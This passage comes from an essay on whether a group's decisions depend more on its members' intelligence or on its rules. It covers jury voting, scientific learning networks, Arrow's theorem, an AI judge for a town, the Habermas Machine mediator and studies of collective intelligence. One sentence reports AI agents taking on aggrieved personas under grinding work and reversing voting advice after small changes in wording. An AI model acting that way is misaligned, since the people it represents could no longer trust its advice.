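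If jurors want to be 90 percent sure of guilt, a unanimous jury of twelve convicts about 0.5 percent of the innocent, and a jury that needs eight votes convicts about 0.9 percent. At this higher standard, unanimity protects the innocent slightly better, but it acquits 86 percent of the guilty, compared with 28 percent under the eight-vote rule.

The model leaves out two features of real juries. Jurors talk before voting, and in many courts a jury that cannot agree causes a mistrial, so one juror cannot force an acquittal. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds each feature and finds general conditions under which jurors can do no better than to vote honestly, in which case unanimity outperforms every other voting rule. Each feature weakens the case for voting dishonestly. If jurors share their impressions first, they have nothing left to infer from one another's votes. And if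 acquittal also requires unanimity, a juror who votes to convict against her own impression may block an acquittal she would have wanted.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory on groups of three and six people. Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The groups' decisions matched its alarming predictions about verdicts less well. The table above is evidence that the same people can be good or bad judges depending on how many votes a verdict needs and whether they may talk first, but it would be unwise to abolish unanimous juries because of it.

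### Scientists who learn from one another

Jurors have only one impression each, whereas scientists can keep gathering evidence. Even so, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks proved in *The Independence Thesis* (2011) that whether able scientists eventually reach the truth can depend on what their colleagues do. They argue that rational individuals can form irrational groups, and that irrational individuals can form rational ones.

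In the model, each scientist repeatedly chooses among several actions, such as which treatment to give each new patient. She sees how well each choice worked, and she also sees her immediate colleagues' results. Luck affects the results, so no finite record proves which treatment is best. Her method is good for working alone if the probability that she chooses the best treatment approaches 1 over time.

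A doctor who always uses the treatment with the best record so far may permanently abandon the best treatment because it did badly on its first few patients. She has to keep experimenting, though less and less often. Suppose that on day n she picks a treatment at random with probability 1/n, and otherwise uses the one with the best record. She will make about seven random choices in the first 1,000 days, and the number keeps growing without limit, so every treatment eventually gets a fair trial.

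Now suppose she joins a group and sees three times as many results as she produces. It seems reasonable for her to experiment less, so she reduces her probability of choosing at random to 1/n³. She can then expect to make only about 1.2 random choices, however long her career lasts. If her colleagues do the same, they may all settle on an inferior treatment because each thinks the others have supplied enough evidence, even though any of them would have found the best treatment alone.

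Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also proved the reverse, that a group can succeed with a method that serves a lone scientist poorly. Suppose each scientist has a favourite treatment, which she uses on day n with probability 1/n, and otherwise uses the treatment with the best record. This is a poor method for someone working alone, since she may never give a better treatment a second chance. But if every treatment has at least one supporter, and some chain of colleagues connects any two scientists, the best treatment always gets a fair trial and news of its success slowly reaches everyone. The doubt that Rich and Liu raise applies here too. These stubborn scientists may not really be irrational, because a scientist who keeps using an unpopular treatment may be doing so for the benefit of the others.

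Kevin Zollman had found a related effect in earlier simulations, where groups of scientists sometimes did better when each saw only a few colleagues' results. If the better treatment does badly for a while by chance and everyone hears about it, they may all abandon it, and then no new data will show that they were wrong. If results spread slowly, somebody is probably still using the treatment when its results improve. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that the effect appears only when learning is hard, because there are few scientists, their samples are small, or the treatments are almost equally good. In other cases, free communication is faster and as reliable, or nearly so.

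One of the theorems in *The Independence Thesis* favours the intelligence view. Suppose a scientist's method leads her to the best treatment whoever her colleagues are, even if they never learn anything. Then any group made up entirely of such scientists will also find the best treatment. This kind of individual ability therefore guarantees an able group, but it is very demanding, and testing people in isolation cannot detect it because some methods that succeed in isolation fail in a group. The guarantee also holds only in the very long run, and does not limit how many patients get the worse treatment first. Finally, the model assumes that colleagues share their results honestly, and ensuring that they do is a large part of what scientific institutions are for.

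### Could clever members change the rule?

Apart from that theorem, these results count heavily against the claim that members' ability fixes a group's performance. The judges, households and jurors in the examples do better or worse when only the rule changes. A defender of the intelligence view can accept this and reply that clever enough members would see what was wrong with their rule and adopt a better one. People discovered all these faults by thinking about them, and most of the remedies are simple. The street needs a noticeboard, and the jurors need a chance to talk. On this account, the examples describe clever people who for some reason cannot change a bad rule.

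This is a good reply, but the members have to change the rule together. Suppose the three judges know one another's opinions and vote on whether to decide the contract case by the grounds or by liability. Judges 1 and 2 both believe the defendant is not liable, and only a vote on liability will clear him. If each judge supports the procedure that leads to the verdict he thinks correct, they will choose to vote on liability by two votes to one. Judge 3 can object that the court is ignoring two of its own majorities, and the other two can answer that each of them thinks one of those majorities is mistaken. All three understand the dilemma, but their vote on procedure has only repeated their vote on the case.

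A group would do better to choose a procedure before any case comes up, when nobody knows whom it will favour. Even then, List and Pettit warn, agreement on which questions come first "will not always be forthcoming", because one person may treat as a premise what another treats as a conclusion. One councillor may decide whether the town can afford new pipes and then whether to promise them, while another is already certain that the town must promise them and concludes that it will have to find the money.

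The other groups have the same problem in different forms. Even if Carol knows all about cascades, she still doesn't know what Bob's test showed. Somebody had to put up the noticeboard before Ann chose, but Ann went first and so had nothing to gain from it. Scientists could agree to share out the treatments so that every treatment gets a fair trial, but each scientist would prefer a colleague to test the one that looks worst. Jurors usually cannot change the unanimity rule.

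Groups do reform their rules, and clever members probably help, particularly if they foresee a problem before anyone has a stake in it. But the group needs a procedure for adopting the reform, and that procedure can also be faulty. If the group uses another procedure to choose it, that one can be faulty too. In practice, a group has to start from a rule that it inherited or that somebody imposed on it.

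All this concerns groups whose members each have a say. List and Pettit point out that a group can meet every demand of their theorem except that one by letting one person's judgements count as the group's. If that person also saw every test result and heard every juror's impression, they would have nobody to copy and no other votes to second-guess. The theorem therefore gives no reason to avoid handing the decision to a single, extremely able judge, except that the other members' opinions would then be ignored.

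## Whether intelligence alone could settle purposes and values

Suppose the town hands its decisions to one extremely able judge, a person or a machine that can learn whatever it needs and acts on its own judgement. If the judge is nearly always right about pipes, few residents will miss having a vote on them. If it also decides what the town should aim for, whether the residents lose anything depends on what an aim is. There may be a right answer to whether the poorest district should go first, whatever the residents think, and then the judge only has to find it. There may be no answer until the residents have worked one out together. Or an aim may bind the town only because somebody with the right to choose has chosen it, in which case the judge's intelligence is irrelevant.

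### Moral facts and better-informed wishes

In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 62 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. If they are right, a better reasoner should discover more moral truths, much as a better mathematician proves more theorems. Some history fits this. In about 1785, when England still hanged men for having sex with men, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay arguing that it harmed nobody and should be legal. Parliament did not begin to legalise it until 1967.

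But Aristotle was at least as clever as Bentham, and he defended slavery. The philosophers in the survey also divided fairly evenly among three rival families of ethical theory, so even those who believe in moral facts disagree about what they are. A much better reasoner might settle the matter, but the town would have trouble knowing that it had found one. A leaking pipe shows that an engineer was wrong, but a judge's mistake about who should get clean water first may never produce evidence that everyone recognises.

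One can also argue for intelligence without appealing to moral facts, by treating people's values as what they would want if they were better informed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, and a helper who knows this would not be helping Fred by handing him box A. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should likewise work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together", and act where those wishes agreed.

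Some predictions of what people would want if they knew more look easy. If a resident opposes new pipes because she wrongly believes that hers are copper, a system that knows they are lead can guess how she would vote if she knew too. It is much harder to predict whether, after a year's thought, she would put another district's children ahead of her own street. Yudkowsky named three problems with such predictions, which he called spread, muddle and distance. Spread means that she might go either way. Muddle means that she would resent the digging if the crew came and resent being passed over if it didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to her as she is now.

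The system would weigh how strong and clear people's preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it, and to stop and call a programmer if people's wishes were too chaotic to predict. Before he finished the essay, he had begun to doubt that his rules about agreement belonged in the starting design. He also thought the system might not govern. It would work out what humanity wanted next, which might be a legislature or a constitution.

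### Arrow's theorem and three ways to get water

Letting the strong preferences of 10 percent of people outweigh the weak preferences of 60 percent is an aggregation rule, and somebody has to choose it. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a very large class of aggregation rules is unsatisfactory.

Suppose the town can build a treatment plant on the river, drill wells, or buy water from a neighbouring city. Three equally large districts rank the plans like this:

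| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | river | wells | city |
| Centre | wells | city | river |
| South | city | river | wells |

Two districts prefer the river to wells, two prefer wells to the city, and two prefer the city to the river. Whichever plan the council adopts, two thirds of the town would rather have one of the others. If the council votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the chair can decide the result by choosing the order. If she wants to buy water from the city, for instance, she holds the first vote between the river and wells. The river wins that vote and then loses to the city.

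Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that the problem extends beyond majority voting. It applies to any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking, however people rank them. Suppose that the group must prefer one option to another whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Then the rule must make one person a dictator, whose preferences the group always follows.

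Many voting systems avoid this problem by giving up the condition about pairs. Suppose five councillors each give two points to their favourite plan and one to their second choice. Three of them rank the river first, then wells, then the city. The other two rank wells first, then the city, then the river. Wells win by seven points to six. If those two councillors move the river from third place to second, the river wins by eight points to seven, although nobody has changed their mind about whether the river is better than wells. A councillor who understands this can reduce the river's chances by ranking it last, even if they like the city less.

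However intelligent the judge is, the theorem applies if it has only the rankings to work with. The economist Amartya Sen's reply was that it should have more. Rankings do not show whether North would hate to buy water from the city or would hardly mind. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen examined what becomes possible once one can compare different people's gains and losses. Suppose the judge can measure how well off each plan would leave each district, on a single scale:

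| | River | Wells | City |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Centre | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| South | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 23 | 17 | 15 |
| Worst-off district | 4 | 5 | 0 |

These numbers fit the rankings that produced the cycle, but comparing them produces no cycle. The river has the highest total, although the town should drill wells if it cares most about the worst-off district. Sen's reply therefore succeeds against the theorem. It also strengthens the case for a very capable machine, which might estimate people's welfare far better than a council could. But the machine would still need a rule for whether to maximise the total or protect the worst-off.

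### Trade-offs with nothing to compute

Farrell and Shalizi raise this kind of difficulty against the idea that general AI could replace officials because it would weigh trade-offs more carefully and dispassionately. They quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, who wrote in 2023 that "you can't optimize a trade-off".

Suppose plan A replaces 900 lead pipes and adds $40 to the average monthly bill, plan B replaces 700 and adds $25, and plan C replaces 650 and adds $30. A computer can reject C because B replaces more pipes for less money. It cannot choose between A and B until somebody tells it how much replacing a pipe is worth. If each replacement is worth 5 cents on the monthly bill, the extra 200 in plan A are worth $10 but cost $15, so B is better. If each is worth 10 cents, the extra 200 are worth $20, so A is better. A faster computer would do these sums sooner but would still need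 somebody to supply that value.

Governments often face such choices, as Simon's example of the Work Projects Administration showed. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a 2026 paper, describes a more recent case, the allocation of kidneys for transplant. In the early 2000s the American system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to the elderly and whether it ignored medical urgency. Patients, doctors and other experts argued about it through many rounds of consultation, and it took twenty years to agree on a formula that weighs ten variables and that a computer can apply very quickly.

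A defender of the machine can answer that people already put a price on safety. They pay extra for safer cars and accept dangerous jobs for higher wages, and American regulators use evidence like this to value preventing one death at over $10 million. A capable system could presumably estimate what replacing a lead pipe is worth to the town in the same way. But people with less money will pay less for safety, so the poor district's pipes would look less urgent unless someone decided to correct for that.

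Some people may also have no exchange rate to discover. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for this. Suppose a resident cannot choose between plans A and B. If she thinks they are equally good, taking a dollar off the price of A should make her choose A, but often it would not. She may just be unsure which is better, in which case a better reasoner could help her. But if Raz is right, some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good either, so no amount of thought will rank them.

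If there is no optimal trade-off between competing aims, a council can't find one either. The trade-off argument shows that choosing an aim involves more than calculation, but it doesn't show that councils are better at the part that isn't calculation. If that part is only an arbitrary choice, a machine could make it at random.

### Aims that form in discussion

Councillors may do more than choose among the aims they already have, because people can come to want something new while they argue. John Dewey made this point in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) with a comic story by Charles Lamb. Some villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, so they burn down a house whenever they want pork. The villagers are ridiculous because they value the pork without considering the houses they lose. Dewey thought that people can judge an end sensibly only together with the means,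 and that they revise the end as they learn what achieving it requires.

The town might resolve to remove every lead pipe within five years and then find that this means closing the main shopping street for two summers. Residents may conclude that they really cared about safe water for children, and that filters in the houses with children are enough for now. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), the philosopher Henry Richardson described how people reason about their aims by making vague ones specific and adjusting them to fit their other aims. His *Democratic Autonomy* (2002) applied this to citizens and public agencies. If he is right, a machine would not find the plan for filters by reading every resident's mind before the meeting.

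The machine might still be able to predict the meeting. Yudkowsky included growing up together among his conditions because he did not want to extrapolate each person in isolation. But to predict a discussion, the machine has to assume who speaks first, how long people talk and what voting rule they use. Changing the voting rule reversed the court's verdict in the contract case, and it would do the same with simulated judges. A perfect predictor could work out what the town would decide under each set of rules, but that would not settle which of those decisions should count.

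This matters less if every reasonable procedure would lead to the same result, which may often happen. Where the result depends on chance or on choices people have not made yet, Yudkowsky wanted the system to leave the options open. He thought there was probably no single grand theory of what people should want, and expected that people would have to "find the answer the hard way, by making the decision".

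### Being right and being in charge

Suppose the machine correctly predicts what the residents would decide, and crews start digging before the residents have decided anything. Many would object even if they liked the plan. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people need politics because they have to act together while disagreeing, including about what justice requires. Counting everyone's vote equally is a way to respect people who disagree. Waldron was mainly arguing against the power of courts to strike down laws, which leaves such questions to a few able judges.

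The philosopher David Estlund gave the objection its best-known wording in *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that her neighbour should stop smoking, but this gives her no right to take away his cigarettes. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are. He still thinks accuracy matters. Tossing a coin between two laws would also be fair, and he argues that democracy has authority partly because it tends to do better than chance. But he rejects epistocracy because he denies that being wiser than everyone else is enough to give someone authority.

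Raz's theory of authority is more favourable to the machine. It holds that someone normally has authority over a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by obeying than by deciding for herself. Passengers on a sinking ship should obey the captain for this reason, and a machine that reliably made better decisions than people might have authority over them too. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Many people would apply that exception to the town's aims, though few would apply it to the repair schedule.

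The residents could also vote to let the machine decide. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, distinguish "consented guidance", where users authorise a system to help them pursue their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets or enforces the goals. A vote would largely answer Waldron and Estlund, at least if residents could later change their minds. But the town would still have an institution, because it would need rules for appointing and dismissing the machine.

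Some cases are difficult for anyone who puts authority first. Yudkowsky agreed that among human beings, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. He was less sure about a genie that warns Fred his wish will kill him and then grants it anyway, which he saw as morally little different from shooting Fred. Similarly, if residents vote fairly to keep a water supply that the machine knows is poisoning their children, anyone who thinks the machine should obey must accept the poisoning or explain why this vote doesn't count.

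### The Habermas Machine

The best-known experiment with AI in this area gave a machine a much smaller task. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a mediator built at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

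In a typical session, five people considered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each participant would rank them. The machine then used the predicted rankings to simulate an election and showed participants the leading statements. The participants ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the machine used to draft new versions. After ranking those, they chose between the original winner and the revised one. The round took about fifteen minutes, and the participants never spoke to one another.

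More than 5,700 people in the United Kingdom took part. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were other participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so professionals might have done better. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

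The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group that split 80 to 20 scored 60 points. Mediation raised the score by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of groups that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. When participants only read and rated one another's opinions, agreement did not change. The statements also reflected minority opinions. Minorities averaged 29 percent of a group, and their opinions had about 29 percent of the weight in the first statements and 36 percent in the revised ones.

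The machine's intelligence was probably not the main cause of these results. In an exploratory analysis, participants' views also converged when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, so the procedure may have caused much of the convergence. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the simulated election contributed most to participants' approval of the statements. The team's small model, trained for this task, also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model without that training. Both models are now old, and a current model might outperform the small, trained one.

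The election raises Arrow's problem again. An earlier version of the machine compared people's predicted welfare, using rules that ranged from maximising the total to considering only the most dissatisfied person. In the later paper, the researchers doubt that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and warn that participants might exaggerate theirs. The Habermas Machine instead uses rankings, which it counts by the Schulze method. Roughly, this method resolves a cycle of majority preferences by overruling the weakest majority. In choosing it for the participants, the researchers accepted that a third option could affect the choice between two others, as it can under the council's points system.

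Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the country, who met for an hour a week for three weeks. They found some evidence that separate groups had moved in the same direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not move. This is modest evidence that one could predict the results of some discussions without holding them. But the participants heard no expert testimony and had only three hours, which is a short time to discover a new aim.

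Several critics think the machine leaves out discussion. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it gives people a secondary role. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement the machine produces. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), he argues that Habermas never meant discussion to aim at consensus, so a machine that maximises approval may work against people's autonomy. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, saying that people might endorse a statement because it fairly records their disagreement. This addresses the worry about forced consensus better than the worry that participants don't have to answer each other's arguments.

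Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object that relying on technology to fix democracy takes the conflict out of politics. Many people may be reluctant to take part for simpler reasons. In the survey reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), respondents were less willing to join a discussion run with AI than one run by humans, and expected it to be worse, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Most had probably never tried one, and people who used the Habermas Machine often liked it, but a town would still have to persuade residents to come the first time.

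The machine would be more useful with larger groups, but also harder to check. A thousand residents could form a hundred tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could at least check their own table's statement. Nobody has yet found a way to stop participants from misrepresenting their views to sway the result. They would have more reason to do so if the statement decided whose street came first.

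Reading and writing would still take up residents' time. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes saving that time by having AI representatives deliberate for them. AI would then replace the residents in the deliberation as well as the mediator, and such representatives are not yet dependable. *Building Political Superintelligence* reports that AI agents given repetitive, grinding work more often took on the persona of aggrieved Marxists, and that small changes in the wording of a shareholder proposal could reverse an AI's advice on how to vote. Even a faithful representative could only argue for what a resident wanted when she sent it, and she would miss the discussion that might have changed her mind. *Agora* (2026) instead uses AI characters to teach people how to find consensus themselves.

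The Habermas Machine replaced only the mediator in an institution that people ran. The researchers vetted the questions and set the order of business, and a non-profit, the Sortition Foundation, recruited the assembly. Tessler and colleagues say any real use should be part of a larger process that selects participants carefully, and the later paper adds that the machine's statements are not meant to be binding policy. If the town used it, the council would still have to decide what to do with the statement.

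### Many values in one system

Other researchers want to build disagreement about values into AI models themselves, an approach they call pluralistic alignment. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions in 2024. If a resident asks whether the poorest district should get new pipes first, an "Overton" model gives her the range of reasonable answers. A "steerable" model answers from whichever set of values she or the council selects. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as people in some population would.

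Each version requires somebody to decide whose values count. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, ask who decides which answers are reasonable, when it is legitimate to steer a model, and which population it should match. They suggest having AI agents argue from defined roles, such as a clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate in a hospital. The system would record why it chose those roles, whether anyone objected, and whose views went into the answer. They have not yet built or tested this. They treat choosing the roles as a governance decision, which the model should not make by guessing from what a user types. The town would have to decide, for instance, whether a model of local opinion should include people who work there but live elsewhere, or the village downstream that drinks from the same river.

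## Evidence from human groups, organisations and countries

It is hard to test who is better at choosing aims, because people who disagree about the aims will also disagree about how to score the choices. Psychologists and economists have therefore mostly studied groups that were given an aim, such as solving puzzles, keeping heart patients alive or buying paper cheaply. Their evidence bears on how far members' ability explains a group's success at a given task, and on whether the same people do better or worse in a different organisation.

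Groups usually beat individuals at such tasks. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists experiments going back to the 1920s, and groups did better in most of them. When Shaw gave people logical puzzles in 1932, groups working on the hardest ones mostly rejected suggestions that were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had proposed it. But comparing four people with one doesn't explain why some groups of four do better than others.

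### A general factor for groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this tendency as a single factor, general intelligence, which is the main thing IQ tests measure. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether groups have a general ability of the same kind.

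Researchers ran two studies with 699 people in all. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, a moral judgement and a negotiation, and then played checkers against a computer. The second had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design problem. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which they called c, accounted for 43 percent of the variation in scores in the first study and 44 percent in the second.

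A group's c was only weakly correlated with its members' average IQ (0.15) and with the highest IQ in the group (0.19). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is about 2 and 4 percent. In the checkers game, a group's result had a correlation of 0.52 with its c but only 0.18 with its average IQ. Groups with a high c shared speaking turns more equally, had more women, and had members who were better at guessing emotions from photographs of eyes.

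The main weakness is the small number of groups. With 40 groups, an observed correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.46, so the checkers result doesn't show that IQ was unimportant. The 43 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because the first factor's share would be about 20 percent even if the five tasks were unrelated. If the tasks have an average correlation of r with one another, the share is roughly (1 + 4r)/5. The average correlation in the first study was 0.28, which gives 42 percent.

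Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples from four studies and concluded that the data did not support a general factor that explains much of the variation in group performance across many kinds of task. According to the World Economic Forum's *We've just uncovered a surprising fact about teamwork* (2017), Credé thinks group performance is too complicated for one factor to explain and depends on things such as leadership and communication. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

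Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, estimate that the common factor, c, explains on average 30 percent of the variation in performance on a typical task across eight samples, and 22 percent in Woolley's second study. Some statisticians want at least 50 percent before they will trust a factor. But the common factor also explained only 30 percent on an ordinary IQ test that Rowe gave to 85 individuals, so rejecting c on this ground would also mean doubting a good deal of research on individual intelligence.

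Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, challenged the other half of the finding. They ran three studies in Britain and India, with 312 people in 106 groups of two to four. They found a general factor, but members' IQs explained about 80 percent of the differences in it. When they combined two of the studies in one statistical model, the figure rose to effectively 100 percent. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women added to the explanation. This research also used few groups, and the tests they took were much like IQ tests.

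The largest analysis is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which Woolley co-authored. It pooled 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. The way a group collaborated predicted its score best, followed by members' skill and then the group's composition. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) describes the measures of collaboration as about twice as important as individual skill.

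This sample is much bigger, but Rowe, Hattie and Munro point out in *High-performing teams* (2024) that the researchers pooled only their own studies, about half of them unpublished, and left out other teams' work, most of which conflicts with their findings. The ranking also doesn't prove that better collaboration causes better results, because a group that is doing well may find it easier to work together.

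The results seem to depend on who runs the study, which is a bad sign. In *g versus c*, Rowe and colleagues counted the attempts to reproduce c up to 2019. Every attempt involving Woolley and her co-authors succeeded, and every independent one failed at least in part. LSE Business Review's *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017) describes one of the failures, a study of groups that worked online. The test used only three tasks, and scores on them hardly correlated.

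Newer studies have found evidence of more than one factor. The 2024 study tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fitted better than one. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reanalysed data from the 1,356 groups and found three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, beneath the general one. The number of factors remains uncertain because the 2024 sample was small and the 2025 paper reused old data.

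### Why the results differ

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Bates and Gupta's groups worked on matrix puzzles and word problems, where a member with a high IQ can often just tell the others the answer. Woolley's groups also had to plan a shopping trip within a budget and type up a text together, which one clever member cannot do alone. Rowe and colleagues cite a review that found a single factor on well-structured tasks such as logical puzzles, but several on tasks that involved planning, conflict or creativity.

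Unreliable tests also make the correlation between members' ability and the group's performance look weaker than it is. If the true correlation is 0.6 but half the variation in each score is luck, the observed correlation will be 0.3. Ability will then appear to explain 9 percent of the differences in performance, when the true figure is 36 percent. Bates and Gupta estimated the relation with a model that removes this kind of error, whereas the 0.15 in Woolley's paper is a correlation between raw scores. The real difference between the two results is therefore smaller than the published figures suggest.

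Groups formed at random also differ less in average IQ than individuals differ in IQ. Individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, but the standard deviation of group averages is only about 8.7 for random groups of three and 6.7 for groups of five, so average IQ can explain less of the variation in group performance. Almost all these experiments assign people at random, so they understate the effect average intelligence would have if one firm hired only from the top of the range and another only from the bottom.

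Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* by choosing who went into each group. They first tested 1,200 people individually on a puzzle about assigning students to rooms, then formed 196 groups of three, some with only high scorers and some with only low scorers. They registered their analysis in advance, so they could not pick a convenient one afterwards. Average skill predicted a group's score about five times as well as diversity of skill did, and nearly twelve times as well as the ability to read emotions from eyes.

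This is the best evidence from small groups for the intelligence view, though it comes from one type of puzzle, and "skill" meant earlier performance on that puzzle. Even so, the best of a hundred statistical models, which used members' ages, habits and earlier scores, predicted only 45 percent of the variation between groups. Groups that sent more messages took longer and did not score noticeably better.

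The eyes test is a weak point in Woolley's account. Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, found that it predicted performance just as well when members only typed to one another and could not see each other's eyes. It may therefore measure a broader social skill, or partly IQ. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) adds that most healthy people score near the top of the test, so it distinguishes poorly between them.

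In two meta-analyses, Rowe and colleagues compared how well c and average IQ predicted a group's performance on a separate, later task. The correlation was 0.26 for c, across 857 groups, and 0.06 for average IQ, across 366. But about 80 percent of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably, and earlier reviews of a much wider literature had found a correlation of 0.28 for average IQ. On these figures, each measure explains less than a tenth of the variation in how well groups do on a new task.

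The outcome of this dispute will have little bearing on institutions. All the groups in an experiment worked under the same rules, so differences in rules cannot explain why some did better, and measuring the effect of rules would require changing them. If Woolley is right, members' IQs alone do not determine a group's performance, but the rest may depend on how members treat each other and on luck.

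### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have most often done this by changing who receives which information. Garold Stasser and William Titus, in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. Candidate A was the best, with eight good traits and four bad ones. B and C each had four good traits and four bad ones, and all three candidates also had some neutral traits.

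In some groups, every member read all the information about both options, A and B. In others, each member's sheet listed all four of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. Each sheet also listed all of B's good points but only one of the bad ones. B therefore looked better to most members, although the four of them together knew everything about A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group can see which option is best only if members combine what each alone knows.

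| | Members who preferred A before talking | Groups that chose A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone had all the information | 67% | 83% |
| Hidden profile | 25% | 24% |

With a hidden profile, 71 percent of groups chose B. Discussion helped the fully informed groups but not the others, though they could have discovered A's strengths by reading their sheets aloud.

Probability explains some of this. If each member mentions any given fact on their sheet with probability 0.3, a fact that all four have will come up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent, while a fact that only one has will come up 30 percent of the time. Members also tend to begin by saying whom they prefer, and when most prefer B, there seems to be little left to discuss.

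The result has held up well. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies covering more than 3,000 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information that everyone had than of the information that only one member had, by about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups in which everyone had all the information. Talking by computer rather than face to face made no difference.

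This is strong evidence for the institutional view, but on a narrow point. Random assignment makes the members of both kinds of group equally able on average, so the gap comes from how the information was distributed and whether it was shared. Cleverer members might realise that others' sheets could differ from theirs, but they still could not deduce what those sheets contained. Simple rules help groups share more of what they know. Stasser and his colleagues later found that more of the unshared information came out when everyone knew which member had been told most about which candidate. The same problem arises with AI agents, and Han built an artificial version of it for them.

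The weakness is that the experimenters arrange the facts to mislead. In ordinary life, information that only one person has may well support what everybody already believes, and then failing to share it does no harm. Nobody knows how many real decisions have hidden profiles. Students who have just met and have half an hour to choose an imaginary president also have less reason to look for missing information than a hospital board does.

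### The same people in different organisations

Surgeons who work at several hospitals provide something close to a natural experiment. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano studied 38,577 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995. They tested whether a surgeon's recent practice lowered death rates, after adjusting for how ill the patients were.

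More recent operations by a surgeon at one hospital were associated with fewer deaths among her patients there, but had no detectable effect on her patients at other hospitals. If her results depended only on her own skill, then having recently done forty operations at one hospital and five at another, she should be able to use what she learned from the forty to help her patients at both.

Huckman and Pisano suggest that surgeons become familiar with a particular hospital's staff, equipment and routines. Like the codes that Arrow described, this knowledge has little use elsewhere. But nobody assigned surgeons to hospitals at random, and a hospital may send more patients to a surgeon whose patients do well there. The study also measures the value of recent practice and leaves out the lasting talent each surgeon brought to both hospitals, so it cannot show that talent is unimportant.

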